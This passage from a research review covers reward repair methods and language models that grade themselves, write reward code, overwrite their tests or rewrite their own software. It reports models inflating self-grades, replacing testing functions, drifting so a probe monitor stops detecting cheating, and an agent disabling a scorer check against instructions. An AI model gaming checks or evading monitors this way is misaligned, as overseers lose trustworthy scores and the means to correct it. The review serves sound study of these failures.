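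| Steering autonomous vehicles as they merge onto a highway | Rewards mean velocity, so the vehicles block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for a cell that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

The experiments compared PBRR with five alternatives. One trains on the uncorrected proxy but penalises the agent for straying from the reference policy. Two learn a reward from preferences without using the proxy, and one of these adds the same kind of penalty. The last two add a learned correction to the proxy, as PBRR does, but choose the comparisons differently, fit the correction by the standard method, or both. Another agent, trained on the intended reward, showed what performance was achievable.

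PBRR ended above its reference policy in all four tasks and matched or beat every alternative. After two corrections it was already well ahead in three tasks, but in traffic control it only matched a method that learns the reward from scratch. The original comparison used three random seeds (independent repetitions of the whole procedure), which is few for methods with such variable results. In a revised version of the paper, the researchers added six more seeds, but ran them for fewer rounds in every task except the garden. PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round in every task except traffic control. No alternative was significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons had begun.

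Both parts of the method contributed to its performance. PBRR was less stable and earned less reward in every task when the standard objective replaced the three-part one. The other correction methods remained less efficient than PBRR even when given the three-part objective, except in traffic control.

Surprisingly, the results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised one. They conclude that the reference policy is useful for the contrast it provides and need not perform well. The quality of the proxy mattered more. PBRR could repair proxies that rewarded good behaviour too little, although this took more comparisons in the garden. When it started from a random reward function, it never reached near-optimal performance in the garden, so the method depends on the designer getting much of the proxy right.

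The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate and network size using comparisons that included runs of a policy trained on the intended reward. A real designer would not have such a policy, so all the methods that learn from preferences look better here than they would in practice.

### A correction without a reference policy

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar method for robots. It also adds a learned correction to the designer's reward, which can be a rough handwritten rule, code from a language model or a function learned from demonstrations. However, it fits the correction by the standard method, with no preference for lowering rewards, and compares short segments of the agent's own behaviour.

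In simulated tasks such as pressing a button or unlocking a door, the corrected rewards trained robots faster than rewards learned from preferences alone. Some of the supplied rewards were very incomplete, including one that gave the robot credit only for moving its hand towards the object. In the tests that used supplied rewards without a correction, success never exceeded 60 per cent. With the correction, it reached 100 per cent. The method also worked with a supplied reward whose sign the researchers had reversed, because the correction network receives that reward's value as an input and can learn that low values are good.

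This was one of the methods that PBRR beat on the reward-hacking tasks, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues examined its behaviour in the tomato garden to find out why. The agent trained on the proxy heads for the trick cell in every run. The runs therefore differ mainly in how many tomatoes the agent passes on the way, and people prefer runs in which it passes more. The correction raises the reward for those few tomatoes, the next agent takes much the same route, and people never see a run through the rest of the garden. A reference policy that takes a different route breaks this cycle.

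The two sets of results are compatible. A robot that moves its hand towards a button is on its way to pressing it, so comparing samples of its behaviour is useful. Once an agent has found a way to cheat, the same method compares one instance of cheating with another. To choose between these methods, designers would need to know which kind of proxy they have, and they may find out only by watching the trained agent.

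### Small corrections with large effects

The other methods' performance often rose and fell as they received more preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to small changes in the reward function that produce large changes in the policy. This is the most important finding in the experiments for a designer who wants to predict what a repair will do.

Suppose an agent can follow policy A, which has a proxy return of 100 and an intended return of 10, or policy B, which has a proxy return of 99 and an intended return of 80. It follows A because A has the higher proxy return. A correction that lowers A's proxy return by 2 switches the agent to B, and the intended return rises from 10 to 80. If the next round mistakenly adds the 2 back, the agent returns to A and the intended return falls back to 10. Raising a third policy's proxy return from 20 to 70 changes nothing, because 70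 is still less than 99.

The designer can therefore infer little about a correction's effect from its size. The effect depends on whether the correction changes which policy scores highest, and to predict that, the designer would have to know which policies are nearly tied for first place. More comparisons between A and B would help, because people would almost always choose B, and fitting those choices would push the two scores further apart. A later error of 2 would then do no harm. But some policy that nobody has compared may still score almost as high as B.

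Such instability occurred in the tomato garden. After about 1,800 preferences, a method that learns the reward from scratch had learned to reward the agent each time it entered a tomato cell, because the preferred run visited more of these cells in many of the pairs. The trained agent therefore stayed at a single tomato and collected the learned reward repeatedly, although the intended reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. This instability could arise without mistaken answers, because the preferences were consistent with both reward functions. Further preferences improved the agent's performance, but the method went wrong again in later rounds.

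Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) describe the general problem in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A learned reward can have a low error on its training data and still lead to a policy that does very badly, because the policy goes to situations that were rare in the data. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a good policy in the worst case, but the error of 2 in 100 in the example was not low enough.

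PBRR was much steadier than the alternatives in the garden, traffic and pandemic tasks. All the methods, including PBRR, refit their reward networks from fresh random weights and train a new policy in each round. This could cause some of the variation, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the methods on its own. The researchers traced the cause in detail only in the garden and suspect that similar errors occur in the larger tasks.

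A designer who used one of the unstable methods would also have trouble knowing when to stop. The researchers could see the rises and falls because they could plot the intended reward. Without that reward, the designer would have to judge each new policy by watching it, much as in manual trial and error.

Even PBRR's repaired rewards can work less well if a policy is trained for too long. New policies trained on these rewards from different seeds reached near-optimal performance in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks. Longer training did no harm in traffic and improved the pandemic policy. In the glucose task, however, training for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse by the intended reward. This suggests that the repaired reward still contained an error that the shorter training had not exposed. The researchers advise using the same amount of training as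 during the repair, so the designer has to specify the length of training as well as the reward.

### Simulated people and real ones

In the PBRR experiments, a program rather than a person compared the runs. It chose between them using the intended reward and the Bradley–Terry formula, so it was most likely to err when two runs were about equally good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that getting enough answers from human experts would have been prohibitively expensive. Two rounds of the pandemic task require 12,482 comparisons, which would take one person over 100 hours at half a minute each. The work might take less time in practice, because each round involves only 158 different runs, and ranking them would answer every comparison in that round.

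The more serious difference is the kind of mistakes people make. The simulated person knows which tomatoes are really wet. A real person watching the garden through the agent's camera would see only healthy tomatoes when the agent is on the trick cell, and might prefer that run to one in which the agent waters the tomatoes. The procedure would then treat the trick as good behaviour. Random noise does not reproduce this error, because it mostly affects close comparisons, while a convincing illusion can make a very bad run look clearly better.

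The researchers varied the random noise in the simulated person's judgements in the garden. A slight increase made no difference. Doubling the noise reduced PBRR's performance, and meant that a pair previously judged correctly 90 per cent of the time was judged correctly 75 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues found a sharper drop in their button-pressing task, where they reversed some of the answers. With a hand-written proxy, the robot succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of answers were wrong, but 46 per cent of the time when 15 per cent were wrong. A method without a supplied reward succeeded 16 and 2.3 per cent of the time, so the proxy still helped, but a designer who knew only the result at 10 per cent would have had little reason to expect such a large drop at 15.

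Checking the repaired reward against a person's judgement has the same weakness. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward function's preferences match those of a human stakeholder. It warns that the measure could mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the stakeholder believes.

Cao and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which five human volunteers answered 400 questions while a simulated robot arm learned to open a window. Each question showed two short animations side by side, and the volunteers pressed a key to choose the better one. The supplied reward was for moving the arm's hand towards the window. With this reward corrected using the volunteers' answers, the arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with a reward learned from the same small number of answers alone.

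The result shows that a few hundred human answers can be enough to complete a sensible but partial reward in a simple task. However, the volunteers also saw the total reward for each animation as a rough guide, which made their answers less independent. If that figure came from the intended reward, the volunteers could see from it which animation was better. If it came from the proxy, it could have led them to repeat the proxy's mistakes. The supplied reward also drew the arm towards the window it had to open, so the volunteers did not have to recognise an agent that scored well by cheating.

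## Language models that score, write or edit their own rewards

A language model, a program trained to produce text, can judge behaviour and write the code for a reward function, the two jobs that people did in those experiments. If it judges its own answers or can edit the files that compute its score, it has some control over its own reward.

### Models that grade their own answers

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An external check scored every answer from 0 to 1. For summaries, this check was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The researchers varied whether the model graded its own answer and whether that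 grade counted toward its reward.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Source of the reward | Average grade minus accuracy, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External check | – |
| Honest | Yes | External check | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

In the Selfgrade condition, the model writes an answer, grades it from 0 to 1 and receives the grade as its reward. The rule that sets the reward equal to the grade never changes, so a model that inflates its grade is falsifying the rule's input, as the agent under the bucket did.

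Africa and Ting first prove that inflation is the best policy. Suppose honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step on average, which is less than 1, and the top grade is always available. Let $a_w$ be the action of giving the top grade and $a$ any honest action. Then, whatever the discount factor,

$$Q(s,a_w)-Q(s,a)\;\ge\;1-r_{\text{task}}.$$

The top grade earns a reward of 1 at every step, so an honest action that earns less now can never make up the difference later. If honest summaries earn 0.2, the top grade's advantage is at least 0.8. A hedonistic agent would reason the same way, but this result is about the best policy and doesn't establish whether ordinary training will find it.

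In each of 500 training rounds, the procedure made the model more likely to repeat its answer and its grade if the reward was above a running average. On summaries, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20, so the model that graded itself wrote worse summaries, as measured by accuracy. A likely reason is that once almost every grade is near the maximum, the reward no longer favours good summaries over bad ones.

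The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts and differ only in whether the grade sets the reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of control over the reward. On summaries, the gap was 0.55 in the Honest condition and about 0.37 wider in the Selfgrade condition. The 0.55 may not all be overconfidence, because a good summary worded differently from the reference gets a low ROUGE score. On the two tasks with clear answers, the gap in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative. In the Selfgrade condition, it rose to about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got 75 per cent of the answers right.

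Africa and Ting caution that larger models might not tamper with their rewards, or might do so more subtly. The models they tested also didn't have to discover a way to tamper, because the procedure required them to give a grade in every round.

### When self-scoring helps

Other researchers have reported gains from this kind of training. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding training, in which a model learns from its own judgements of its answers. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most such methods improve the model's answers but not its ability to judge them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Simonds and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from a self-assigned reward improved performance without reference answers.

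A model can improve in this way if its judgement contains knowledge that its answers don't yet reflect. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it:

$$r(y\mid x)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Suppose a model answers a sum with 7 in 60 per cent of attempts and 8 in the rest. Training on this reward makes 7 more likely, which improves the model if 7 is correct but makes it more reliably wrong if the answer is 8. The reward adds no outside information about which answer is correct.

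Zhou tested the premise on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, generated answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and trained to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without writing out its reasoning. A hidden check compared every final answer with the correct one. Over three runs, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent on average, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent.

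Here the answers themselves had become more convincing. Zhou kept the original judge frozen for this comparison, and it accepted 65 per cent of the model's wrong answers before training and 89 per cent afterwards. A panel of three models from different developers still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree to pass one. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and left the rest of the training unchanged, the gap did not grow and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

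The amount of inflation depends on how often the model is wrong. Write $c$ for its accuracy, $p$ for the share of answers the judge passes, $f$ for the share of wrong answers it accepts and $m$ for the share of right answers it rejects. Then

$$p-c=(1-c)f-cm\;\le\;1-c.$$

The model's accuracy was 21 per cent, so the judge could overstate its performance by at most 79 percentage points. After training, the gap was about 74 points. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84 per cent, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it was about 9. This helps to reconcile the results, because a model that is usually right makes few errors for training to reward.

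Zhou also found a way to prevent the inflation. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, it accepted 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when it was only told to recompute. When the commit-first verdict was the training reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers throughout training. This works because the judge could solve about 93 per cent of those problems independently, and because each problem, unlike a one-sentence summary, has a single correct answer to compare against.

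### Models that write the reward as code

A language model can also write a reward function for another agent. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early system of this kind. The system gives GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions, and a separate program trains a robot policy on each. The system keeps the candidate whose policy does best and gives GPT-4 a report on how each part of that reward changed during training. GPT-4 then revises the function, and the cycle repeats.

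One of its revisions, for a robot hand turning an object, changed a constant in the rotation reward, rewrote the formula for the distance between the fingers and the object, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. A person editing a reward by trial and error makes similar changes.

Eureka selects the best candidate reward using a task score that people wrote. On 20 of the 29 tasks, this score was whether the robot had succeeded. The model does not revise the score, and Ma and colleagues treat it as the ground truth. By this measure, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent on a scale set by the human results. Part of the advantage may come from the search, because Eureka could try up to 400 candidates per task (five searches of five rounds each) and chose among them by the same score used to compare its rewards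 with the experts'.

This division of labour suits tasks where success is easy to check but too rare to learn from. A robot rewarded only for finishing a job may never finish one by chance, so it needs intermediate rewards, which the model supplies. However, if the task score omits something the designers care about, the loop provides no feedback that would correct the omission.

### How the reward writers compare

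*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares Eureka with its successors under equal training budgets. It also shows one round of Eureka on a simple task, pressing a button with a robot arm. All eight candidate rewards passed the initial check, but the policy trained on the best one succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. A designer would have had trouble predicting this from reading the eight functions, since the differences appeared only after training.

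Later rounds of revision helped less. Most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped, including keeping the best policy found during training and giving the model summarised feedback. *MLREF* (2026), another successor, reuses parts of earlier reward functions. It runs its search three times and returns the reward function from the best run, so it also needs a way to rank the results.

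Some systems try to work without the task score. *RDA* (2026) replaces Eureka's numerical report with a visual one, in which a model examines the robot's behaviour and diagnoses what went wrong. In the 2026 comparison, RDA designed rewards without access to the task score, and a model judged completion from frames of the robot's behaviour instead. RDA was less consistent on two sets of tasks, one with assistive robots and one with humanoids, where success may depend on things a camera does not show.

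The same researchers then built a better version, ERA-U, which also designs rewards without the task score. It ranked above all but one of the methods that used the score. However, they chose its components by trying 24 configurations on four tasks and measuring each with the task score. People's definition of success therefore still shaped the method, though it no longer guided the design of each reward.

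Two of the researchers also watched the trained robots and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated fairly well with the task score for simple arm movements (0.78), but only weakly for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned at least three-quarters of the maximum score, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A scripted robot could earn a similar score by hopping backwards, which shows that the humanoid score is easy to exploit. The correlations are rough because they come from only two raters, both involved in the study.

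In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reward had improved by the standard people supplied, but that standard was misspecified.

### Models that overwrite their tests

A model that writes programs may be able to change the tests that score them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling. A loophole in the environment let the model replace the testing function with its own. The model learned to use the loophole without being instructed to, because training rewarded it for doing so.

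*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper in which Qwen3-4B can also overwrite its tests, reports some success in preventing this form of cheating. Its best methods did not significantly increase cheating, and the resulting models programmed about as well as those trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, reordering the training data each time, and found that realistic defences often failed.

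The defence they studied most closely is a monitor, which flags suspected cheating so that the training procedure can subtract a penalty from the reward. One monitor was a much larger language model that read the response. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being trained. With either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating. They counted a run as cheating if exploits outnumbered correct solutions or if the model's accuracy collapsed.

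They then built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Monitors that were right 90 or 70 per cent of the time did at least as well as realistic monitors of the same or higher initial accuracy. The artificial monitors' mistakes were random, so the model could not learn to trigger them.

How accurate a monitor has to be depends on how often the model can solve the problems honestly. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90 per cent accurate monitor, cheating earns 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25, given that the model solved about 35 per cent of problems when cheating began to spread. A penalty of 3 for every flagged response reproduces both figures. If the monitor's accuracy is $a$ and the model solves a fraction $s$ of the problems, the same arithmetic gives

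$$\text{cheating}=3.5-3a,\qquad \text{honest}=0.5+3s-3(1-a).$$

Honesty therefore earns more points on average when $a>1-s/2$. The table shows these averages at several levels of accuracy, assuming that every solution compiles and the monitor's errors are random.

| Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Honest, 35% solved | Honest, 60% solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 | 2.30 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
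| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

When the model solves 35 per cent of the problems, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5 per cent of the time. When the model solves 60 per cent, the threshold falls to 70 per cent. This fits another of their findings, that adding easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor.

The calculation is too optimistic for a real monitor, whose accuracy can change as the model adapts. When a language model acted as the monitor, cheating responses increasingly included reassuring text. Explanations after the code appeared in 29 per cent of them, compared with 5 per cent in runs without a monitor, and printed test cases with labels rose from 5 to 21 per cent. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the monitor's errors, so neither alone explains how the model got past it.

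The model first exploited cases that the probe had misjudged from the start. After cheating had become common, the model's internal activity shifted so that the probe no longer recognised the cheating. This happened even though the model received only a penalty and training did not optimise directly against the probe's workings.

The researchers also trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs. It prevented cheating when they repeated those runs and suppressed it in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the model's internal activity still shifted away from what the probe could detect, which the cheating rate alone would not have revealed. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work during training. They also found that stronger intervention suppresses cheating better but gives the model more incentive to evade the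 monitor.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a different loophole in a model that had already learned to cheat from examples. Four interventions each brought cheating below 20 per cent, but only penalties and the removal of cheating examples before training preserved performance on the real task. With the examples removed, cheating stayed near zero throughout later training, another case in which trusted data protected a learner. All four methods required some access to the true reward or to labels that identify cheating, which designers may not have outside an experiment.

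### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program, but it tests each change instead of proving it useful. It starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model together with the software that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent examines its past failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own software to add it. The system scores each new version on programming tasks and archives those that can still edit code. Any archived version can become the parent of a new one, including a version that scored worse than its own parent.

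After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. On a second benchmark, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive did worse. The improvements carried over to other language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes successors such as the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which uses a measure based on a whole branch of related agents to choose which agents to develop further.

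The agents could edit their own tools and working methods, but not the language model inside them or the process that selected parents. People still set the reward, which was a benchmark score. In these experiments, the agents improved their means of reaching an objective and left the objective unchanged, as a realistic agent would.

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in which the language model claimed to have used tools when it had not. One agent reached the maximum score of 2 after only two modifications, but the fault was still there. The agent had disabled something the scorer relied on to detect the fault, despite instructions to leave it alone. Selecting purely by score would have favoured this agent over another that scored 1.67 by reducing the fault itself.

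Zhang and colleagues report that agents cheated in this way less often when the scoring code was hidden from them, but give no rates. They found the case by examining an agent with a perfect score and report it because it is striking, so it shows that such cheating can happen but not how often. Accounts of incidents outside planned experiments are even weaker evidence of frequency, because they rarely include a comparison group of similar agents under different conditions. Wong and colleagues mention one such incident, in which agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and note that reward hacking is one suggested explanation.

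Editing a test does not show that a model has changed its own goal. The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine was frozen, so whatever goals its training had given it stayed the same while the software around it changed. Training did change Qwen3-4B, but the model may only have learned that replacing the tests earns points. To show a change of goal, researchers would need to find that the model pursues something different when there is no test to edit. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that learned to cheat during training also began to misbehave in other ways. That evidence is more relevant, but it doesn't show that a model set out to change its goals.

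### Automated researchers that repair other models

Language models can also repair faults under supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, flattery, invented facts and reward hacking. Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each fault. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained the target model for about 30 minutes. They shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

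People chose the benchmarks that defined success, three to five for each fault. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}.$$

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closed half the gap to 1. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not win by doing well on only some of them. They rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

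The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the target model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate audit using simulated adversarial conversations, the repaired models did better in almost every case. This is much stronger evidence than an account of a single incident, because the untrained models served as a comparison group. The methods repaired a model's behaviour through training, and the automated researchers did not alter their own rewards.

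Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced human researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. The automated figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which exaggerates it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, let automated researchers find promising methods, and then refine those methods.

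The design depended on supervision. The automated researchers could not see the test questions, a separate program did the scoring, and a monitor had to approve the code before each run. Even so, a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated the benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods in the final results came from a cheating attempt. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so the count excludes any cheating it missed. Chen and colleagues warn that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that others might.

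In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some training on how to behave well. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution scored 65 per cent on the audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through the developer's full training. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this same audit score, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

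Chen and colleagues caution that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further reinforcement learning, and the methods may have damaged abilities that weren't measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research of this kind could produce convincing results that contain serious errors neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the research. That risk is greatest where people find it hard to judge the work. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing faults that existing benchmarks can measure. If a new or rare fault had no benchmark, someone would have to recognise it and find a way to measure it before their automated researchers had a score to improve.
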